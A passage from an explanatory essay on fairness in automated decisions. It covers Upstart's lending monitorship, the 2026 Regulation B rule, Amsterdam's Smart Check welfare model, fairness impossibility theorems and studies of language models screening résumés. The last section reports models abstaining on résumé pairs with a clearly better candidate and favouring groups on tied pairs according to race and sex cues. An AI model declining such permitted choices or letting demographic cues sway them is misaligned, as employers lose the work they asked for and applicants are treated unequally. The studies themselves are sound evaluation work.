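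The same work shows that search strategies that need little computation are very effective at finding workable alternatives, so a lender that hasn't looked for one can't use these mathematical results as a defence.

The monitor focused on two candidates, Model 2 and Model 4. Both would have approved more Black applicants and narrowed the gap. Model 4 would have narrowed it further, bringing every group's ratio to at least 90 per cent. The table shows the estimated changes from Upstart's existing model. Upstart uses its own measure of error and keeps the definition confidential, but a higher number is worse.

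| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee for each loan, so it would collect more with either model, while the banks and investors that fund the loans would expect to earn less. But the profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, so any departure from them appears to reduce profit. The monitor knew this assumption was false. On loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted more defaults than occurred. The estimates also leave out good borrowers whom the existing model refused (the selective labels problem again).

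When the monitor tested the models on predicting default alone, Model 2 did as well as the existing model. This suggests that much of Model 2's extra error came from predicting early repayment, which matters to investors but doesn't mean that the new borrowers would be unable to pay. Model 4, by contrast, would have refused fewer people who would repay but lent to more people who would default. Whether that is an improvement depends on the cost ratio, and the monitor thought the extra defaults could be a further reason against Model 4.

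The monitor said it would probably have recommended Model 2. But Upstart replaced the model being tested before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor recommended that the company use the same method on later versions.

### Two rules for an acceptable loss of accuracy

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the two could not agree on how much less accurate an alternative model could be before Upstart was entitled to reject it.

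Neither courts nor regulators had specified how much accuracy a lender must give up for a smaller racial gap. Under the official commentary at the time on Regulation B, which implements the federal credit discrimination statute, the test was whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact. Some courts ask for an "equally effective" alternative and others for a "viable" one.

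The monitor based its rule on the uncertainty about how accurate a model will be. To test a model, Upstart divides past loans into parts, trains the model on all but one, measures its error on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The errors vary from part to part. Using five parts, the monitor calculated that the average had a standard error of 10 points, which means that a fresh test would give an average within 10 points of the old one about 68 per cent of the time. The monitor would accept any alternative whose average error fell within that range, if it also met the other conditions. Model 2 qualified but Model 4 didn't. Upstart normally takes at least 15 measurements, which would shrink the range to about 5 points, and Model 2 would then only just have qualified.

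Upstart objected that this was statistically unsound and would cost too much accuracy. Its own method compares both models on the same parts of the data and examines the differences. Some invented figures for five parts show how the two rules can disagree:

| Part of the data | Error of existing model | Error of alternative | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 480 | 484 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 493 | 3 |
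| 3 | 500 | 504 | 4 |
| 4 | 510 | 515 | 5 |
| 5 | 520 | 524 | 4 |
| Average | 500 | 504 | 4 |
| Standard error of the average | 7.1 | 7.2 | 0.3 |

Under the monitor's rule, the lender should adopt the alternative, because 504 is well within 7.1 points of 500. Under Upstart's rule, the lender should reject it, because it is worse on every part and the average difference is almost 13 times its standard error. The errors in the first two columns vary so much because some parts contain loans that are hard for any model to predict. Comparing the models part by part removes that variation.

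Upstart's method is better for determining which model is more accurate. The monitor replied that it was asking whether the difference is big enough to matter. It argued that by adopting a model with a known range of uncertainty, Upstart had implicitly accepted any performance within that range. I don't think accepting the range means accepting a lower average within it, just as a commuter whose train takes between 25 and 35 minutes hasn't agreed to a timetable that makes every journey four minutes longer.

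The standard error is also an odd measure of what matters to a business, because it depends on the amount of data. With a hundred times as many loans, the standard error in the example would fall from 7.1 to about 0.7. The monitor's rule would then prohibit the four-point loss it previously allowed, even though the loss would cost the banks just as much per loan. Upstart's rule also becomes stricter as data accumulates, because smaller losses become detectable.

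The monitor had more direct evidence that small differences in accuracy may not last. It trained two simplified models on loans from before December 2018, one of them designed to reduce the racial gap. On other loans from the same period, the less discriminatory model's error was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the model beat the other one on two of the five parts of the data. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the monitor could not use Upstart's full model and had chosen which variables to remove using data that included the later loans.

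Relman Colfax's best argument was that under the stricter rule, which requires equal measured performance, a lender will rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative model. Developers tune the existing model to do as well as possible on a particular measure, so an alternative that also aims at a smaller gap will usually do a little worse on that measure. Even an elaborate testing programme, it said, then risks becoming "window-dressing". Upstart answered that it depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. It also said that its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but Relman Colfax did not verify this.

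Some lenders avoid this argument by deciding in advance how much accuracy they will give up. Relman Colfax gives the example of a 5 per cent fall in KS, a common measure of how well a model's scores separate defaulters from people who repay. If that means a proportional fall, a model with a KS of 40 could drop to 38. Lenders may take the figure from their ordinary quality checks. A lender that doesn't rebuild a model when its accuracy slips by 5 per cent over time can't easily claim that the same loss is too much to accept for a smaller racial gap.

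The same reasoning gives a much smaller tolerance for Upstart. It typically updates its model only if the new version improves the error by at least one point, because updating has drawbacks. So Upstart already treats differences of less than a point as too small to act on, but Model 2 lost 4.8 points.

With a fixed tolerance, everyone knows beforehand how much accuracy the lender is willing to give up. But the limit is the same however much applicants gain, whether a model barely narrows the gap or closes it. The monitor mentions that a lender might make an exception for an unusually large benefit. A target could go further by specifying how much loss the lender should accept for a given reduction in the gap, but the three-step test doesn't do this.

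The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the disagreement unresolved. Upstart had adopted the 90 per cent cut-off for starting a search. It planned to use a more traditional method for reducing disparities when the ratio was between 80 and 90 per cent, and its newest technique only below 80 per cent, citing operational costs.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

In arguing for Model 2, the monitor assumed that US credit law prohibits unjustified disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance regulator, issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal statute on credit discrimination, does not prohibit it. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

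The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) relies mainly on the statute's wording. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit statute forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the CFPB finds nothing in it about effects. The Federal Reserve had relied on congressional committee reports when it wrote the earlier regulation in 1977.

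Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and most came from individuals. The critics' strongest legal point is that, in the same 2015 case, the Court also held that the Fair Housing Act's section on property lending covers disparate impact, even though that section doesn't mention effects and resembles the credit statute. The CFPB replies that the section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. It says the exemptions in the credit statute are different because they let lenders openly consider factors such as age or marital status.

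Critics also cite a clause that makes punitive damages depend partly on how intentional a violation was, which seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB reads the clause as referring to degrees of intent. A 1976 Senate report also stated that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB accepts this as evidence of what Congress wanted but gives it less weight than the statute's text.

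The two sides also disagree about policy. The CFPB worries that lenders who fear liability will start making decisions with race in mind, and that the burden on AI developers could hold back models that would expand access to credit. Critics answer that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. Model 2 would have applied the same criteria to every applicant, but Upstart would have chosen it because of its effect on Black applicants. To the critics, choosing it removes an unnecessary barrier, but the CFPB's objection to balancing outcomes by race seems to apply.

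Lenders still may not use proxies, but the new commentary covers neutral criteria only if someone designed or applied them as proxies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people in a protected group. The monitor's test did not consider intent, only where a variable's predictive power came from. A model that learns a proxy for race without anyone noticing could therefore fail the monitor's test and still be lawful under the new wording.

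### What the law still requires

The change does not affect the Fair Housing Act, so disparate impact remains a basis for liability in mortgage lending. Some states also have their own disparate-impact rules. The industry has challenged New Jersey's in federal court, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A national lender may therefore have to keep looking for less discriminatory alternatives for some of its loans but not others.

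Federal agencies are unlikely to pursue this issue. An executive order in April 2025 directed them to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing it, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

Courts decide for themselves what a statute means, so they may not accept the CFPB's reading of the credit statute. One federal appeals court has held that the statute covers disparate impact, and another held the same in a decision that the Supreme Court later vacated on other grounds. Two more have assumed it without deciding. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations challenged the rule in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer,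 2026) announced the suit. It is a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second suit against the rule.

Lenders must still give rejected applicants a statement of the specific reasons if they ask for one. The statute itself requires this, and the 2026 rule dealt with other matters: disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Under Regulation B, a lender must name the main factors, such as high debt or a short credit history, and cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

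Such a letter could help the woman the bank refused at a 15 per cent risk to find a mistake in her credit record or work out what to change before she applies again, but it would not tell her whether the bank refuses Black applicants more often or whether it had rejected a model that would have approved her. Finding that out requires the decisions on thousands of other applicants and access to the model, which Upstart's monitor had only because the company agreed.

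## Amsterdam's welfare check: how wrongful investigations are shared between groups

Upstart's monitor compared approval rates, which don't show how many rejections were wrongful. The city of Amsterdam was better able to count wrongful selections when it tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, because city staff then examined those applications.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to the city's investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. An investigation may also delay money the applicant needs. More than half of these investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over from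 caseworkers the initial selection of applications to investigate.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its documentation through a public records request. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back the totals. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated, while avoiding bias against vulnerable groups and outperforming its caseworkers. The city projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year.

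The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. If an application scored above 0.56, the model labelled it "investigation-worthy".

According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, one investigator checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and an official in another department decided on the benefit. Although a flag was not a refusal, an investigation leaves an applicant worse off than if her application had gone straight through, so a flag is an adverse decision even if she eventually gets the benefit. Here an application meets the standard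 if it needs no further investigation, and a wrongful flag is a flag on such an application.

Needing investigation is a much broader category than fraud. The city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, put fraud at around 3 per cent of applications and asked the city to drop the project. Amnesty International wants a ban on all such risk profiling by governments (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering*).

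### Four measures of the same flags

Lighthouse Reports published percentages for applicants with and without Dutch nationality under the first version of the model. For a thousand people in each group, they work out like this:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Missed | 261 | 243 |
| Correctly left alone | 393 | 226 |

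The journalists compared the groups in four ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag rate | All flags ÷ whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Error share | Wrongful flags ÷ all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Burden | Wrongful flags ÷ whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongful flag rate | Wrongful flags ÷ people who met the standard | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on three of the four measures. But the error share, which is one minus the precision, is higher for Dutch applicants, so a flag is more likely to be a mistake when the person flagged is Dutch.

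The city chose to equalise the burden because it reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that the groups should share this harm evenly. It rejected the error share as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the predictions.

The burden is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to investigate the people it flags and count everyone else. To calculate the wrongful flag rate, the city must also know how many unflagged applicants met the standard. For those applicants, the journalists' figures relied on caseworkers agreeing that there was nothing to investigate. This is a milder form of the selective labels problem that lenders have.

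### How base rates enter

The burden and the wrongful flag rate have the same numerator, so dividing the burden by the rate gives the share of each group that met the standard. That share is 13.70/25.86, or 53 per cent, for Dutch applicants and 17.68/43.88, or 40 per cent, for non-Dutch applicants, which makes the base rates about 47 and 60 per cent. Caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population, so this sample was heavily selected and ordinary applicants would have had much lower base rates.

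With base rates this far apart, equalising the burden does not equalise the wrongful flag rate. If Smart Check had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 28 per cent of the Dutch applicants who met the standard and 37 per cent of the non-Dutch ones. The city's measure divides by all applicants, including those who did need investigating, so a group with a larger share of them looks better.

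An identity connects all these quantities. Write *p* for a group's base rate, *v* for precision, *m* for the share of applications needing investigation that the model misses, and *w* for the wrongful flag rate. In a group of *N* people, *pN* need investigating, and the model correctly flags *pN*(1 − *m*) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrongful ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrongful flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who met the standard gives

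$$w=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m).$$

This is the equation at the centre of the argument by Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. On the Amsterdam figures it comes out as

$$\text{Dutch: } 0.888\times0.656\times0.444=0.259$$

$$\text{Non-Dutch: } 1.482\times0.500\times0.592=0.439$$

The results necessarily match the published rates, because *p* and *m* come from the same figures. The first factor is 1.67 times as large for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, the second 0.76 times and the third 1.33 times. The second and third almost cancel out, so in this arithmetic nearly all of the gap in wrongful flag rates corresponds to the difference in base rates. If the model had been equally precise for both groups (60 per cent) and had missed the same share in each (50 per cent), it would still have wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the Dutch applicants who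 met the standard and 49 per cent of the non-Dutch ones.

### COMPAS and the impossibility theorem

Researchers took up this problem after a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will be rearrested. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labelled 44.9 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23.5 per cent of white ones. The company behind COMPAS and several researchers replied that COMPAS was fair because a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Chouldechova showed that a score with this property must have unequal error rates when the groups are rearrested at different rates, as they were here (51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants).

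Chouldechova's result follows from the identity. If a model has the same precision in two groups with different base rates, it cannot also have the same wrongful flag rate and the same miss rate in both. (This assumes that some of its flags are right and some are wrong. A model that never flagged anyone wrongly would escape.)

A more general theorem, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, concerns the scores themselves and needs no threshold. It considers three conditions:

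1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People who meet the standard have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who don't meet the standard have the same average score in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a scoring method can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information predicts every outcome with certainty. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, so replacing the model with human judgement would not avoid the conflict.

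An operator therefore has to choose whether to equalize precision or error rates between groups. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains that equalizing one leaves the other unequal.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem rules out closing every gap completely, but it doesn't prevent an operator from narrowing several gaps at once, as the Amsterdam figures show. Lighthouse Reports overstates the theorem when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

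Suppose the city had cancelled a quarter of its flags on non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random. Precision would have stayed the same, while the other three gaps would have shrunk. Or suppose it had found a much better model, one that caught 90 per cent of the applications needing investigation in each group and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the rest. All four gaps would have been smaller:

| Gap between groups, in percentage points | Original model | A quarter of non-Dutch flags cancelled | Much better model |
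| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag rate | 18.5 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| Error share | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Burden | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Wrongful flag rate | 18.0 | 7.1 | 0 |

Cancelling flags at random would be a poor policy because it uses nationality openly and lets through 88 more applications per thousand that need investigating. But it requires no better information than the city already had, so the trade-off that Lighthouse Reports describes is not mathematically certain.

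Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of precision and error rates that keep two groups within a chosen distance of each other on every measure. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, they found many such combinations as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points, and more when the base rates were close to 50 per cent. Amsterdam's test sample was favourable in both respects, but ordinary applications would be less favourable because their base rate is much lower.

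They also looked for near-equality in five real datasets. It was possible for men and women in Taiwanese loan data, however many people the operator selected. It was never possible for rural and urban students taking a German exam in Ukraine, whose base rates differed by 18 points, without making the selection less precise. Because the search used outcomes that were already known, it could show only that a suitable set of people existed. Building a model that would have picked those people in advance is much harder.

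Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that near-equality requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, and that this requirement tightens as the tolerance approaches zero. This is compatible with the findings of Bell and colleagues, because a tolerance of 5 points is far from zero.

### Reweighting the training data

Before putting Smart Check into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's own measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 per cent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

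The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few operators do before replacing people with a model. These mistakes affected women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the model's pattern.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants in the data needed investigating, and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants did. Among those who needed investigating, each Western applicant would count as 1.25 people and each non-Western applicant as 0.83. Among those who didn't, each Western applicant would count as 0.83 and each non-Western applicant as 1.25. Each group would then count as about 50 people who needed investigating and 50 who didn't. Inferring nationality from housing or income does less to improve a model's predictions on the weighted data, and the model can score an applicant without her nationality as an input.

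Reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's measure. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in the error share between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The original model was also more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting widened this gap, which the city had not examined.

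The evidence for the improvement is somewhat shaky. When the city reran its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report, although Lighthouse Reports considered the results substantively the same.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the correction might leave other biases in place, such as bias against women with a migration background, or against such women in particular postcodes. Testing more groups can help, but *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair.

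### The live pilot

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the city's register entry. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and it wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and investigations were hardly more likely than before to find a problem.

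In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. The project had cost roughly 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The team had wanted about another year of testing, but its pilot manager accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model didn't discriminate.

Some of the reversal may have been chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the men, a 22 per cent difference would mean it wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Even a model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged more people than this, chance is a less likely explanation. Either way, 1,600 applications are too few to expect an exactly equal burden. A usable target would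 need to state the largest tolerable gap and how many cases it takes to detect a larger one.

The city went back to relying on caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged disproportionately many women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that returning to the old process was a decision to accept its biases. Nobody can say whether the model or the caseworkers were worse during the pilot because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection by then.

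### What a higher threshold could have fixed

The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", a far higher share than among real applicants, and a model trained on such data overestimates the risk.

As a rough calculation, suppose half of the training cases needed investigating but only 7 per cent of live applications did, and the applicants did not differ in any other way. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 0.07/0.93 to adjust for the lower base rate gives odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9 per cent. To flag only people with at least a 56 per cent chance of needing investigation, the city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.94.

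Raising the threshold would have reduced both investigations and wrongful flags, but it would also have missed more applications that needed a closer look. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this part of the problem. It is harder to say whether Smart Check would then have chosen better than the caseworkers, because that depends on how well it ranked live applicants.

A higher threshold may not fix the reversed bias. If it cut the chance of a wrongful flag from 20 to 4 per cent for Dutch applicants and from 15 to 2 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, the gap would narrow from 5 percentage points to 2, but the Dutch rate would go from a third higher than the non-Dutch rate to twice as high. The city cannot control this ratio with a single threshold, because the ratio depends on how each group's scores are distributed above it.

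Separate thresholds for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants could have equalised the burden. But the city would have had to use nationality in each decision, and to investigate some non-Dutch applicants when it would not have investigated a Dutch applicant with the same score.

### Long's case against equal error rates

Equalizing wrongful flag rates usually requires a separate threshold for each group too, if the scores are calibrated and the base rates differ. Long argues that unequal rates are not unfair in themselves, so fairness is no reason to equalize them.

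His main example is a teacher who marks essays from two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 essays that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. In both sections, 80 per cent of the Bs she gives are right. She gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are wrong. So she marks down 10 per cent of the students who deserve an A in section 1 and 40 per cent of those in section 2.

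A student in section 2 who wrongly got a B can complain about his grade, but Long thinks he cannot also complain that the marking was unfair to his section, since he has no reason to wish he had been in section 1. The teacher would have marked his essay the same way there, and a B from her would have had the same 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Long argues that if an inequality gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, then nobody has a complaint about it, and it is not unfair.

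The argument carries over to Smart Check, because the model gives two applicants with the same 15 features the same score whatever their nationality. An applicant might object that she knows she did nothing wrong, and that innocent applicants have a 44 per cent chance of being flagged if they are not Dutch and a 26 per cent chance if they are. Long answers that the decision-maker doesn't know who is innocent and can only treat people fairly given the evidence. If the city did know, and still had to investigate some innocent people, it should choose them by a lottery with equal odds. Long thinks equal error rates appeal to us because they resemble that lottery.

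I find this persuasive for one applicant whose features stay fixed, but less so if the choice of features is in dispute. Someone could reasonably ask why the city chose 15 features that so often make compliant non-Dutch applicants look suspicious, and whether other features would do so less often. That complaint is compatible with Long's own objection to avoidable errors.

He also points out that equalising error rates can hurt the group it is meant to help. If officials used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, equal error rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, because they have the higher base rate. Some of them would then go without money that equally risky white defendants received.

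Unequal rates can still matter indirectly. They may be a symptom of miscalibration, or lead outsiders to make harmful generalisations about a group. Wrongful decisions may also do more damage in a community that has already suffered many of them, and Long accepts that this would justify a higher threshold for that community. This is a serious consideration in the Netherlands because of the childcare benefits scandal. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. If a needless investigation does more harm to people with that history, the city has a reason to investigate them less readily, even if the groups' base rates are equal.

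### Does fairness require calibration?

Long considers calibration necessary for fairness when errors are equally bad for everyone. Suppose a risk score of 8 means an 80 per cent chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60 per cent for Black defendants, and judges detain everyone who scores 8. The chance of being detained needlessly is then 20 per cent for white defendants with that score and 40 per cent for Black defendants. This is equivalent to using accurate scores and openly setting a lower threshold for detaining Black defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues add that if the same score means different risks in different groups, its users have an incentive to treat those groups differently.

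Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, reply that it depends on how someone uses the scores. They count a practice as unfair if it is discriminatory, which roughly requires that it leave a social group worse off than others. In their first case, Ann and Bob choose films using scores meant to give their chance of enjoying each one. The scores are accurate for women but not for men, so Bob watches films he dislikes and skips ones he would have enjoyed. Miscalibration makes men worse off here, and can do so even when men and women have equal error rates.

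In Loi and Heitz's second case, a judge sees only the labels "high risk" and "low risk" and denies parole to everyone labelled high risk. Men and women have separate thresholds, set to equalise the error rates, so the same label no longer means the same risk for both. Loi and Heitz count only one harm, which is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. They conclude that the miscalibrated labels discriminate against nobody, because men and women who would not have reoffended are kept in prison equally often.

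Long would presumably reject the second case, because it measures how badly off each group is by an error rate whose importance he disputes. Loi and Heitz acknowledge in a note that they average the harm separately for people who would reoffend and people who wouldn't, which they suggest may be justified if the two deserve different treatment. If we average over the whole group instead, equal error rates no longer guarantee equal harm. Amsterdam's burden has the same form as this whole-group average, so the city had taken a position, perhaps without realising it, on whether applicants who needed investigating belong in the comparison.

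The city's error shares of 40 and 33 per cent don't prove that Smart Check was miscalibrated against Dutch applicants. Chouldechova notes that calibrated scores can have unequal precision at a given threshold, because one group may have more people far above it. To test calibration, the city would have to compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants with the same score.

Even that test would rely on the investigators' verdicts, and the city admitted that labelling an application "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. Long raises a similar problem with COMPAS, which predicts rearrest rather than crime, so biased policing could make its scores misleading about the risk that judges care about. In Amsterdam, it would not take much bias to reverse which group's flags were more often mistaken. If investigators were too hard on non-Dutch applicants, and 50 of the 354 supposedly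 correct flags per thousand were wrongful, the error share for non-Dutch applicants would rise from 33 to 43 per cent, above the share for Dutch applicants.

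## Résumé screening by language models: wrong choices, ties and abstention

Amsterdam's investigators could review a flagged application and decide whether the flag was right. An employer can't check a rejection this way, because it almost never learns how the applicant would have done the job. Researchers who test automated screening have therefore started writing the résumés themselves, so that they know in advance which candidate is better.

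Most recent tests concern large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A recruiter can give one a job advertisement and a pile of résumés and ask for a shortlist, without training a model on past hires.

### Pairs with a known better candidate

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 186 real job advertisements and generated a résumé for each that met exactly the stated requirements. They made weaker versions by deleting one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding the same number of preferred ones. The better candidate in each of these pairs has every qualification the other has, plus at least one more. To create ties, they reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and gave the two copies names or awards that suggested different races or sexes. They showed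 6,809 pairs in total to nine models, which could choose either candidate or abstain.

A model can get an unequal pair wrong by choosing the weaker candidate (an "unjustified selection") or by declining to choose (an "unjustified abstention"). For the median model, 93 per cent of these errors were abstentions. The table below gives approximate averages over one, two and three differences for four of the models. The last column covers ties for software engineering jobs only.

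| Model | Chose the better candidate | Abstained | Chose the weaker candidate | Abstained on ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 4% | 0.3% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 9% | 1% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 31% | 2% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 10% | 18% | 18% |

The smaller Llama model looks slightly better than the larger one in the first column, but it chose the weaker candidate about nine times as often. An employer with spare recruiters might reasonably prefer the larger model, because its failures mostly create more work for them. Castleman and colleagues draw the same conclusion about high-stakes decisions in general, but it holds only if someone reviews the cases on which the model abstains.

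The models did worse when the candidates were close. When two candidates differed in only one respect, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87 per cent of the pairs written by Claude and 93 per cent of those written by Gemini. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 44 and 50 per cent. Close pairs are probably common in competitive hiring, so the averages above may overstate how well the models would do there. However, all nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer and larger ones generally did better.

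Some of the "errors" are debatable. In one pair, the stronger résumé differed by a sentence claiming technical curiosity and a passion for industry trends. Six of the nine models abstained, as many recruiters would. In another pair, the job required a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", and the weaker résumé listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained, which counted as an error even though the candidate's work history might have met the requirement. The method assumes that every qualification listed in a job advertisement is a real advantage, but advertisements are not written that carefully.

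The researchers repeated the test with anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, editing the qualifications in the same way. For software engineering jobs, the models chose the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average and abstained wrongly 10 points more often, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

### Should a model abstain on a tie?

Castleman and colleagues count any choice between equal candidates as an error, because only something irrelevant to the job could have decided it. A model that chose between equals at random would therefore get the worst possible score on their measure, even though it would give both candidates an even chance and treat nobody unfairly. Handing a true tie to a recruiter takes time and cannot lead to a better hire. If there is only one place, somebody still has to be rejected (a problem discussed in "Donor kidneys").

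It matters more whether the choices favour one group. When awards or memberships signalled race and sex openly, the models chose white men in 14 per cent of the equal pairs and candidates from the other groups in about 24 per cent. When only names differed, the rates ranged from 10 to 12 per cent across the groups. The models also chose white men least often when they had to pick someone, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Castleman and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected for earlier findings of bias against women and Black applicants.

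They report one exception, that white software engineers did better than Black ones when models could abstain. However, the published selection rates by race for that job are identical to the rates by sex for every model, so someone probably copied one set of figures into the wrong table.

How often a model abstains also depends on how the request is worded. When a person rephrased the instructions, Gemma 3 12B chose the better candidate in 69 per cent of unequal pairs, down from 96 per cent, and abstained on 89 per cent of ties, up from 37 per cent. The new wording had in effect moved the threshold at which the model abstains. An employer that edits its instructions for clarity could therefore unknowingly change which errors the model makes.

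### Models that do not reject

When a model abstains, the employer at least knows there may be a problem. It is harder to notice when a model approves people who don't meet the job's requirements.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, built 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India by a similar method and gave them to four models with publicly available weights. They asked for judgements in six forms, including a shortlist decision, a score out of 100 and a checklist in which the model marked each selected qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four models reliably detected preferred qualifications that the researchers had added. The rate at which they detected the removal of required qualifications ranged from 26 per cent for MiniMax-M3 to 87 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

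The fifteen experts who reviewed the material agreed with the intended order of the résumés only 81 per cent of the time, so ambiguous editing may explain some of the misses. But it can't explain why one model missed many more removals than another on the same résumés.

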